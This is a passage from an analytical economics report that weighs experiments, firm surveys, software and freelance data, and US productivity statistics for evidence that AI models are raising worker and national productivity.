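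METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. People who turn down paid work rather than give up a tool clearly value it, but they may value it for making the work more pleasant rather than faster. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Assigning whole developers this way would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the developers who rely on AI.

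### Whether better models make better workers

The experiments described so far compare having an AI tool with having none. But to use test scores as evidence about the economy, we need to know whether people get more done when their model improves. The most direct test is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), which randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with either no AI or one of 13 language models of different sizes and release dates.

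Most participants came from the online research platform Prolific, after a screening that turned away about 90% of applicants. The nine tasks, three for each profession, took about 26 minutes on average. Consultants advised a textile company on whether to expand to Greece, using two long reports by the International Monetary Fund. Data analysts worked out whether a new checkout page had increased an online grocer's sales. Managers chose a steel supplier for a construction project. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven. A participant earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for a grade of five or more.

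Merali finds that each year of model progress cuts the time a task takes by 8%. If that held for a decade, tasks would take less than half as long. Merali attributes 56% of the gain to greater computing power used in training and the rest to better methods.

However, the 8% combines the effect of having any AI with the effect of having a newer model. Merali related the time taken to the model's release date, in months since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and counted people without AI as month zero. If every model had come out two years after ChatGPT and cut the time by 15%, this method would find a fall of about 8% a year, even though no model was better than another.

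Comparing only the people who used AI gives a cleaner test. Those using a model trained with ten times as much computing power took about 6% less time. The margin of error runs from roughly 16% less time to 6% more, so the result does not establish an effect. But with only 316 AI users in this analysis, or about 24 per model, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

Merali also separates "agentic" tasks, which require several steps in other software, from tasks that consist of analysis and writing. In one agentic task, managers planned improvements to a company and scheduled them in a spreadsheet.

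| | Analysis and writing | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in time per year of model progress | 10.7% | 4.8%* |
| The same, allowing for participants' backgrounds | 10.5% | 9.6%* |
| Rise in earnings per minute from having any AI | $0.83 | $0.18* |
| Rise in grade from having any AI | 0.82 | 0.27* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Access to AI raised earnings much less on agentic tasks than on the others, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Agentic tasks may also benefit more slowly from better models, but the evidence is weak, because that difference nearly disappears once Merali controls for participants' abilities, experience with AI and other characteristics. Participants could only exchange text with the models, which could not open a spreadsheet or send an email. The results are therefore of little use for judging today's agents, which can do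 both.

### When the person holds the model back

Merali had the models do the analysis and writing tasks on their own, and the graders marked the quality of their answers in the same way as people's. A tenfold increase in training computation raised the models' grade by about half a point, and the best models averaged more than six out of seven. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had.

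People improved on the weaker models' answers, but those using the strongest models handed in worse work than the models produced alone. Someone with one of the strongest models could probably have earned the $15 bonus by pasting in its answer. Merali concludes that people pull good answers down towards their own level. Another possible explanation is that they never saw such good answers, because they gave the model only part of the task or described it badly.

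Here the model's ability rose a great deal but the quality of its users' work did not rise at all, so a model's ability can't be assumed to measure its users' productivity. This is not straightforward evidence against an economic transformation, because an employer who noticed the same pattern would have a reason to let the model do such tasks alone. An experiment that gives AI to workers can't measure what would happen then.

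### An 81% gain and a 6% saving

Merali reports that AI raised earnings per minute by 81%, before bonuses. This seems hard to reconcile with the time people took, which averaged 26.7 minutes without AI and 25.0 minutes with it, a 6% reduction that could easily be due to chance.

People without AI earned an average of $0.98 a minute and people with AI earned $1.47, which is 50% more. The 81% figure comes from a calculation that adjusts for profession and task. It is higher partly because it divides the gain by a much lower baseline of $0.69.

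The rest comes from how averages work. Suppose two people each take 25 minutes to do a $15 task, earning $0.60 a minute. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 37. Their average time falls by 6%, from 25 minutes to 23.5, but they now earn $1.50 and $0.41 a minute, an average 59% higher than before. A few people who finish very fast can greatly raise average earnings per minute while barely changing the total hours, which an employer who pays by the hour would care about.

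### How old the evidence is

Trials take a long time to be published. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba in which 302 support workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The experiment took place in August 2024, but the paper came out in May 2026. If time horizons doubled every four months, they grew almost fortyfold in between.

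The trial also lasted just 17 days, and the day after it ended, Alibaba gave the agent to all its support workers. Firms often do this when they like a tool, and it leaves no control group for studying effects that take months, such as workers learning to supervise the agent better or managers redesigning the job.

METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, used some of the newest tools of any experiment described here and is the hardest to interpret. We can't learn much from any of these results about working with a model like Fable 5.2. They are better evidence about how people and AI work together in general, which may change more slowly than the models do.

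### From a task to a working week

AI can save a lot of time on one task but only a small share of a worker's total hours. Suppose an accountant spends eight hours of her 40-hour week drafting reports and emails, and AI cuts that time by 40%. She saves 3.2 hours, or 8% of the week. If she spends an extra 1.2 hours checking the drafts and correcting mistakes, she saves only two hours, or 5%.

The table leaves out checking and assumes that people spend the time they save on more of the same work.

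| Share of the week AI helps with | Time saved on those tasks | Share of the week saved | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 9% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 426% |

If AI did all the accountant's drafting instantly, she would get only 25% more done. A change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would require large time savings across most work, or new products and discoveries that aren't counted in a calculation of time saved.

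Most of the experiments measured selected tasks, so their results should be discounted in this way as estimates for whole jobs. The customer-support study is a partial exception, because answering chats was nearly the whole job. Its 15% gain is therefore more impressive than it looks next to the 25% gain in speed on the consultants' tasks.

The accountant's employer also has to find a use for the two hours. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that the benefit of AI depends on an organisation's hierarchy, its incentives, its workers' skills and whether it changes its targets to make use of AI. They offer no new data. If the accountant's targets stay the same, she may use the saved time for longer breaks, which would add nothing to measured output.

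Merali makes a similar calculation for the United States, using a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The formula multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and the average gain on those tasks over the next decade. To estimate that gain, Merali starts from the 81% and assumes that the time tasks take falls by 8% a year for five years, which brings the gain to 175%. This gives about 20% more output over ten years.

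But a 175% gain means that a person does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so the same work takes 64% less time. Using 64% in the formula, as in the accountant's case, gives a result of about 7%. The result would be somewhat higher if firms did more of the tasks that had become cheaper. Both calculations also rely on the doubtful figures of 81% and 8%.

Even the full 20% would add about 1.8% a year to growth, far below the 30% a year that defines explosive growth. The most important number in the formula may be the 19.9%, a 2023 estimate that Merali holds fixed for the whole decade. If AI came to affect four times as many tasks, the result would be four times as large. Experiments with workers can't be used to estimate how many tasks AI affects, because the researchers choose the tasks beforehand.

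## What records of use by firms and workers show

Surveys, company logs and data from online marketplaces can give some idea of how much of the economy's work AI reaches, but experiments can't. Adoption, depth of use, spending and output are separate measures, so a rise in one isn't necessarily a sign that AI is changing the economy. A firm can adopt AI and hardly use it, use it heavily at little cost, or spend a lot on it and produce no more than before.

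### How many firms use AI, and how much

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of the firms used AI. Estimates from other surveys are very different.

| Survey | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | December 2025 | 18% of firms |
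| US Census Bureau | mid-2026 | 22% of firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms only | November 2025 | 78% of firms |
| McKinsey | 2025 | 88% of organisations |

The mid-2026 figure comes from *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026), and the others come from Yotzov and colleagues.

Around the end of 2025, the share of American firms using AI was 18% by one estimate and 78% by another. Part of the gap probably comes from the survey questions. Yotzov and colleagues gave firms a list that included robots, self-driving vehicles and other machine learning, and counted a firm as a user if it ticked any item. In their survey, only 41% of firms used language models to write text. Estimates also depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. In February 2024, the Census survey found that 5% of firms used AI, or 9% when it gave larger firms more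 weight.

Someone making a point about adoption can therefore choose a figure that supports it. Changes over time in the answers to a single question are more informative. The Census share rose by four percentage points in eight months, and the share of British firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in about nine months.

Adoption figures also count firms where one person occasionally asks a chatbot for help. Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives how much they used AI themselves. In a typical week, 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for longer. The executives averaged about 1.5 hours a week, and American employees about 1.8.

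An employee who uses AI for 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week, and gets twice as much done in that time as she would without it, produces 4.5% more that week. Even a very good tool has a small effect when it is used this little. But use is growing quickly. British executives went from 0.9 hours a week to 1.4 in less than a year. Hours are also becoming a worse measure of use as agents do more of the work unattended.

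### Small effects so far, larger ones expected

Of the executives, 89% said AI had not changed productivity at their own firms over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. They expected larger effects over the next three years.

| Country | Effect on employment, past three years | Expected effect on productivity, next three years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.09% | +2.3% |
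| Britain | −0.14% | +1.9% |
| Germany | +0.07% | +0.9% |
| Australia | +0.32% | +0.9% |

Across all four countries, AI had raised productivity (here, sales per employee) by an average of 0.29% in three years, or about 0.1% a year. The executives expected it to raise productivity by another 1.4% over the next three years, cut employment by 0.7% and raise output by 0.8%.

These averages are rough because executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted any effect above 5% as 7.5%, any smaller effect as 2.5%, and no effect as zero. A firm that had doubled its sales per employee would count as 7.5%, and a firm with a gain of 0.5% would count as either 2.5% or zero, depending on whether its executive thought the gain worth mentioning.

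The overall averages also weight each country by how many of its firms answered, and about three quarters of the answers came from Britain and Germany. Weighting countries by the size of their economies instead raises the expected productivity gain from 1.4% to about 2%. That would improve on the weak growth of recent years, but it would be far from transformative.

The executives have been good at predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, and they have no obvious reason to play down a gain. But separating AI's effect from everything else that happened to a firm in three years is a less familiar task than forecasting sales. The developers in METR's trial couldn't tell, even on the same day, whether AI had made them faster. The survey also leaves out firms that don't exist yet, which matters if the largest gains go to firms that organise themselves around AI from the start.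 And it ended in January 2026, before the release of the models that made most of the progress on freelance projects.

Employers do not always benefit from the time their workers save with AI. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes interviews that Anthropic's economists held at 58 American client firms. One manager complained that employees saved ten hours a week with AI and used the time to walk their dogs. The firms that had done best had reorganised work around AI, for example by having programmers help design the product and talk to customers.

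The economist Nicholas Bloom, who worked on the executive survey, calls it a puzzle that adoption is everywhere while productivity gains remain hard to see. This is less puzzling given the depth of use, because wide but shallow use should produce small gains, whatever the technology might do later.

### From lines of code to software people use

Programmers use AI more heavily than other workers and leave detailed records of their work, so software is the best field for studying how individual productivity gains affect the output of finished products.

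In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

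Early adopters of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted it, so the researchers compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed, as the customer-support study did. The announcement itself made little difference. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. Output per developer came close to doubling only in April 2026, the tenth month. Under the strictest controls for what was happening at the company each month, the gain was 50%.

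People don't seem to have gamed the public target much, for instance by splitting one change into three, since pull requests grew larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the increase. The company didn't have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before.

The extra code made more work for reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The gains were concentrated in newer code, with hardly any in the company's old code. Because the company encouraged the use of AI tools and put no limit on spending on them, He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

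Merged changes are still not a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI coding tools. The first completes lines as the developer types, the second writes code alongside the developer, and the latest works alone on whole tasks. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations.

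| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The same developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Lines of code are a poor measure of output, so the fall from a factor of 2.8 to 1.3 is more informative. Demirer and colleagues attribute this fall to the work that humans still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release.

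They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. This number expresses how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another, and below 1 each input is essential. A common formula shows what 0.25 implies. Suppose code (*X*) and human review (*H*) matter equally, and both start at 1:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles while review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an infinite amount of code would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but with any weights, almost all the benefit comes from the first increases in code, and further progress in writing code adds very little until review improves too.

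The two studies are fairly consistent. Demirer and colleagues found 65% more pull requests but only 20% more releases with tools that work alongside the developer, the main kind used at the company with the target. If the same proportions held there, the company's 50% gain would mean about 15% more finished software. Nobody has measured that, and a company that releases software on a fixed schedule might put more into each release rather than release more often.

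People also have to want the software. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's and Chrome's stores, less in Google's, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them.

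This is among the best evidence that success at tasks does not automatically raise output, but it has two large gaps. App stores leave out the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies, where much of the benefit may be, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly. The limit applies only while people do the later work. At the company with the target, automated reviewers were already taking over some of that work without an obvious rise in mistakes. If that continues, growth in releases could start to catch up with growth in code.

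### Freelancers, new hires and everyone else

A client can drop a freelancer by not placing another order, so any effect of AI on jobs should appear early in freelance work. Data from Upwork, the marketplace that supplied most of the Remote Labor Index's projects, mostly fit this expectation. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which covers 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. Education, experience and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the freelancer's hourly rate became a better one. Clients apparently cared less about a freelancer's skill once AI could provide a decent substitute.

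Other figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu, *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), gives counts of Upwork postings by the data company Vollna. In 2025, writing projects fell by 32% and translation projects by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3%, but postings of all kinds fell by 19.1%. The overall decline, which could have many causes besides AI, was therefore about two thirds as large as the entry-level decline.

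Some freelance work has grown. Upwork and OpenAI's joint study *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026) found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. According to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings of the same kind and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, AI-related work took about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

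These comparisons are between different projects, and ambitious clients may be more likely to mention AI. OpenAI and Upwork also benefit if people believe that AI creates work. Still, their result is compatible with the decline in exposed work, because AI can eliminate small jobs while making larger ones worth attempting. On the Polish platform Useme, the number of copywriting contracts fell by 12% in a year while their median value rose by more than 22%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu*. The median can rise when the lowest-value contracts disappear, even if nobody's pay improves.

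Studies of ordinary employees seem to contradict each other. According to Yotzov and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found in Danish worker and workplace records that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024. In the United States, "Canaries", by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, used payroll data to estimate that AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI by 16%. Their August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%.

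Job vacancies have weakened too. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and a French research group, which compares occupations within the same sector. In France, vacancies grew 12.4% less between ChatGPT's release and the third quarter of 2026 for each additional ten percentage points of exposure to AI. The figure was 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden. The French shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for entry-level jobs, which doesn't obviously fit the idea that only young workers are affected.

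Much of the conflict may arise because some records count vacancies and others count employees. If 100 people leave a firm of 1,000 each year, and AI means it needs to replace only 80 of them, its hiring falls by 20%, but its workforce shrinks by just 2% in the first year and nobody loses a job. Vacancies would fall sharply while employment barely changed. Young people would suffer most even if vacancies fell equally at every level, because experienced workers who can't find a new job usually stay in their current one, while new graduates don't have one.

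Firms' reports are consistent with this. Two thirds of the firms in Anthropic's interviews hired fewer people than they would have without AI, but only two firms had abolished a job and dismissed someone as a result. Nine had cut back on contractors. The firms were all Anthropic customers, not a representative sample. In the executive survey, British firms that thought AI would reduce their workforce expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring less. The Danish figures also end in 2024, before agents became common.

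It is less clear whether AI caused the weak hiring. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as technology companies were recovering from a pandemic hiring boom. Remote work may also explain the gap for young workers. The jobs most exposed to AI mostly involve computer work that people can do from home, and firms may avoid hiring beginners if they are hard to train remotely. The Stanford researchers compared young people with others at the same firm, which rules out the firm's general troubles as the cause but not a new reluctance to train beginners. In the original study, they found that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole gap. Coface's economists accept that their figures do not isolate AI's contribution.

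The total effect on jobs has been small. Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, points out that American unemployment is 4.1%, half a point higher than when ChatGPT appeared but low by the standards of the past half-century. Low unemployment is only weak evidence against a coming transformation, since people who lose work to machines often find other work. Job losses among translators and junior programmers, if real, would also be only weak evidence for one, since ordinary technologies have caused similar losses in other occupations.

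### What spending on AI can show

Spending looks like firmer evidence of AI's usefulness than executives' claims in surveys, because a customer who renews a large contract has presumably found some use for the tools. Fast growth in AI developers' revenue would be hard to explain if the tools were useless. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study of how firms' spending on AI relates to their use of labour, notes that the evidence is still thin. Headline revenue figures also need care, because companies and journalists often multiply the latest month's revenue by 12 and report the unaudited result as annual revenue.

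If AI developers together sold $150 billion of services a year, that would be extraordinary for an industry that barely existed in 2022, but it would equal only about 0.5% of American GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion. Even this overstates the industry's share, since some customers are abroad and adding up revenue counts some sales twice. For example, if a software company pays a developer $60 to use a model and sells the resulting product for $100, the two companies have $160 of revenue, but the final customer has paid only $100.

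Fast revenue growth from a small base is consistent with both a transformation and an ordinary successful industry. If those sales tripled every year, they would pass $4 trillion in three years, or about 13% of today's American GDP. Spending on that scale would be strong evidence of a transformation, but the projection assumes that customers will find 27 times as much worth paying for, and whether they will is disputed.

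Spending on AI is not a reliable minimum estimate of its benefit, because firms buy new tools to find out what the tools are worth, and some turn out to be worth little. Several of the firms in Anthropic's interviews had bought AI software that newer models made obsolete within months. Firms may also spend money just to keep up with rivals. If two builders competing for a contract both pay for AI to write longer and more polished bids, each has higher costs and the same chance of winning.

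The benefits of AI can also exceed what users spend on it. A shopkeeper who used to pay a freelancer $50 to translate a leaflet may now use a free chatbot. He still gets his translation, but recorded spending falls by $50 and the AI developer earns nothing. The benefit can also grow while revenue shrinks. Suppose a law firm pays $10,000 a year for a system that saves it $100,000 of work, and competition cuts the price to $2,000. The firm's net gain rises from $90,000 to $98,000, but the developer's revenue falls by 80%. Such cases may be common, because the price of a given benchmark score is falling five- to tenfold a year.

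Estimating the benefit of AI requires comparing what customers produce with it to what they would have produced without it. Developers' spending on data centres doesn't show this difference, because it counts towards GDP as investment before any customer has benefited from the data centres.

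## AI in national productivity statistics

If AI helps firms throughout an economy produce more, the gain should eventually appear in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The most closely watched figure covers the American nonfarm business sector, which also excludes government, charities and households but accounts for about three quarters of GDP.

### The American record

In the third quarter of 2026, American productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6%, according to ANI (2026), an Indian news agency. This means it rose by about 0.9% during the quarter, which would compound to 3.6% if it continued for a year. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

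Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the longer trend. In the third quarter of 2025, productivity grew at an annualised 4.9%, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, according to The Productivity Institute. Official estimates also change after publication. The first estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 was 1.4%, and the next was 2.1%.

The latest productivity figure may well be revised up too. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts GDP growth in that quarter at 4.3%, up from 3.4% in the estimate available when the productivity figure came out. If the whole revision fell on nonfarm business output and the estimate of hours worked didn't change, productivity growth for the quarter would rise from 3.6% to about 4.8%, but growth over the year would rise only from 2.1% to about 2.4%.

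Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also gives 2.2% as the average since 1947, so the recent pace is normal by post-war standards. The average also depends on the starting point. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the bureau's annual figures.

| Period | Average growth a year |
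|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.2% |
| 2020 to 2025 | 1.5% |
| 2022 to 2025 | 2.4% |

In 2020, restaurants, hotels and shops laid off many workers whose output per hour was below average, so average productivity jumped. Later growth looks slow when measured from that high point. In 2022, hours grew faster than output and productivity fell by 1.5%, so measuring from that year makes later growth look fast. Because ChatGPT was released near the end of 2022, comparisons of productivity before and after its release overstate any improvement.

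Britain has done much worse. Its output per hour grew about 2% a year in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis and roughly 0.5% a year afterwards. In November 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the British government's official forecasts, cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. British firms can buy the same models as American firms, and 71% of them used AI in the executive survey. Access to AI therefore can't by itself explain why American productivity grows faster.

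### The claim that a harvest has begun

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who co-wrote the customer-support study, argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect had become visible in national figures. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He thought the United States was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", in which that investment starts to produce benefits.

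His argument relied on a revision that cut earlier employment estimates by about 403,000 jobs, while economic growth still looked strong. If the same output took fewer hours, productivity must have been higher than people thought. Official productivity figures for all of 2025 came out the following month. The revised figures in this table are from Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*.

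| Measure of productivity growth | First estimate | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2025 compared with average for 2024 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 compared with fourth quarter of 2024 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 alone, annualised | 2.8% | 1.8% |

Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7% is close to productivity growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, but well above growth in the annual average. Both measures are valid, but the first covers only changes during 2025, while the second also depends on how productivity moved during 2024. The annual average grew by 3.0% in 2024, so by that measure growth slowed in 2025, the year when the gains from AI were supposed to have begun.

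He was right about the effect of the employment revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. He was less accurate about output. He cited economic growth of 3.7% for the fourth quarter of 2025 before any official estimate existed, and the revised figures put growth in nonfarm business output at 1.5%. Productivity growth since then has been respectable, at 2.1% over the latest year, but it hasn't accelerated.

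### Other reasons for faster growth

American firms' output grew by 2.6% in 2025, while hours worked grew by only 0.4%. AI might explain the gap, but firms may also have been getting more work out of existing staff because they had hired too many people earlier or were unsure about future demand. ColoradoBiz reports that economists attributed the strong productivity growth of late 2025 to slower hiring and to AI investment, which boosted output.

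Weak hiring can also raise average productivity without making anyone more productive. Suppose a firm has nine experienced workers who each produce $60 an hour and one beginner who produces $30. The average is $57. If the beginner leaves and the firm does not replace her, the average rises about 5%, to $60, although the firm now produces less. American firms may have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, so AI could be causing some of this effect without improving how people work.

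Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that a lack of hiring may also be keeping productivity down. This could happen if people stay in jobs that suit them badly because few firms are recruiting.

Tariffs complicate the figures for 2025. Importers rushed to bring in goods before the tariffs began and bought less afterwards. GDP is the sum of spending on final goods, changes in firms' stocks, and exports, minus imports. If goods are counted as imports before they are counted in stocks, output looks too low in one quarter and too high in the next. Uncertainty about tariffs may also have made firms reluctant to hire. These effects could make productivity grow quickly for a few quarters, but they are a poor explanation for several years of faster growth.

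The business cycle also affects productivity growth. In a downturn, firms often keep more workers than they need because finding and training replacements is expensive. When sales recover, they can raise output before hiring anyone, so productivity rises. Some of the productivity growth in 2023 and 2024 was probably this kind of recovery from the fall in 2022. That explanation becomes less convincing the longer growth stays above 2%.

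Workers' share of the income from output has also fallen, from 53.8% at the end of 2025 to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. One would expect this share to fall if AI were taking over work that firms used to pay people to do. But it has been declining since about 2000, long before language models, and it also falls when weak hiring makes it harder for workers to bargain for higher pay.

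### Investment in AI equipment

Spending on AI equipment has grown very fast, and it counts towards GDP before anyone benefits from the equipment. According to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026), American investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualised 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and spending on software grew at 9.6%. Total business investment grew at 12.7%, its fastest pace since 2020.

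Much of the equipment is imported, which reduces the effect on GDP. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by only $4 billion, even if the data centre then stands idle.

Building data centres also takes labour, so the immediate effect on productivity is even smaller. If the people who build them produce about as much per hour as everyone else, a construction boom raises output and hours by the same proportion and leaves productivity unchanged. The boom may also draw resources from other work. Home building fell by 3.3% in the same quarter, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres.

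Once the equipment is running, it can raise labour productivity simply because each worker has more capital. Growth accounting, used earlier for Britain, separates this from better use of existing resources:

labour productivity growth = total factor productivity growth + capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour

If capital's share of income is 0.35 and capital per hour starts growing two percentage points faster, labour productivity grows 0.7 points faster even if total factor productivity does not change. This equals the difference between 2.2% and 1.5% growth. A rise in labour productivity alone therefore can't rule out extra equipment as the explanation, though this calculation doesn't show that equipment is the cause.

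### Comparing industries

Economists can look for AI's effect by checking whether productivity has grown faster in industries that use it more. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming did this for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in November 2025, using a national survey that asked workers how much time generative AI saved them. The time saved came to about 1.6% of all hours worked, which they estimated could have raised productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. Industries where workers reported saving more time also tended to have faster productivity growth relative to their own growth before the pandemic.

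This is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI were raising productivity, but there are other possible explanations. AI use is highest in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. Baily, Byrne and colleagues report in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that 31% of job postings in that sector mentioned AI and related skills in May 2026, compared with 7% across all sectors. Firms in the sector also moved to remote work unusually easily and hired heavily during the pandemic. If cutting the surplus staff later raised productivity there, AI use and productivity would rise together even if AI had no effect.

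Causation could also run the other way, because a firm that is already doing well has more money for new software and more time to experiment with it. Subtracting earlier growth doesn't remove the effects of the pandemic, as in the Economic Innovation Group's comparison. There are also few broad industries to compare, so one or two can determine the result.

The time savings are doubtful because they come from workers' own estimates, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial. Workers also do not always spend the time they save on more work. The executives surveyed earlier reported much smaller productivity gains.

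Better evidence would require an event that gave some industries or regions AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Italy, for example, blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023, but that is far too short to affect annual productivity figures.

### The productivity J-curve

The harvest phase Brynjolfsson describes is the second half of the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. To get much out of a major new technology, firms have to train staff, redesign jobs and build new processes. This work is investment, because it produces benefits for years, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output as they do a new machine. Measured productivity therefore understates true productivity while firms are making these investments, and overstates it later when the benefits arrive.

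Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. It moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning the business around AI, and their new work is worth as much as what they used to produce.

| | Measured output per worker | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| During the redesign | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Afterwards | $115,000 | $115,000 |

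Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%. True productivity rises by 15%, all of it after the redesign. A statistician who saw only the measured figures would underestimate productivity in the middle period and overestimate its growth at the end.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that including hidden investments connected with computer hardware and software would have put the level of American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. They inferred the size of these investments partly from firms' stock-market valuations, so the estimate would be too high if investors had overvalued the firms.

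The J-curve does not obviously fit recent US data. Productivity fell in 2022, but mostly before ChatGPT was released, and it has grown by at least 2% every year since. AI could still have caused a dip if growth would otherwise have been higher, but identifying that dip requires an estimate of growth without AI, and so does measuring any later gains.

### Steam, electricity and computers

The stronger argument for patience is historical. The table gives approximate dates for three earlier technologies that economists often compare with AI.

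| Technology | Early milestone | Large productivity gains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | Britain, after 1830 | more than 60 years |
| Electricity | Edison's first power stations, 1882 | American factories, 1920s | about 40 years |
| Computers | First commercial microprocessor, 1971 | United States, 1995–2004 | about 25 years |

The economic historian Paul David explained why electricity was slow to raise productivity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Few owners wanted to do this while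 their old buildings and equipment were still usable.

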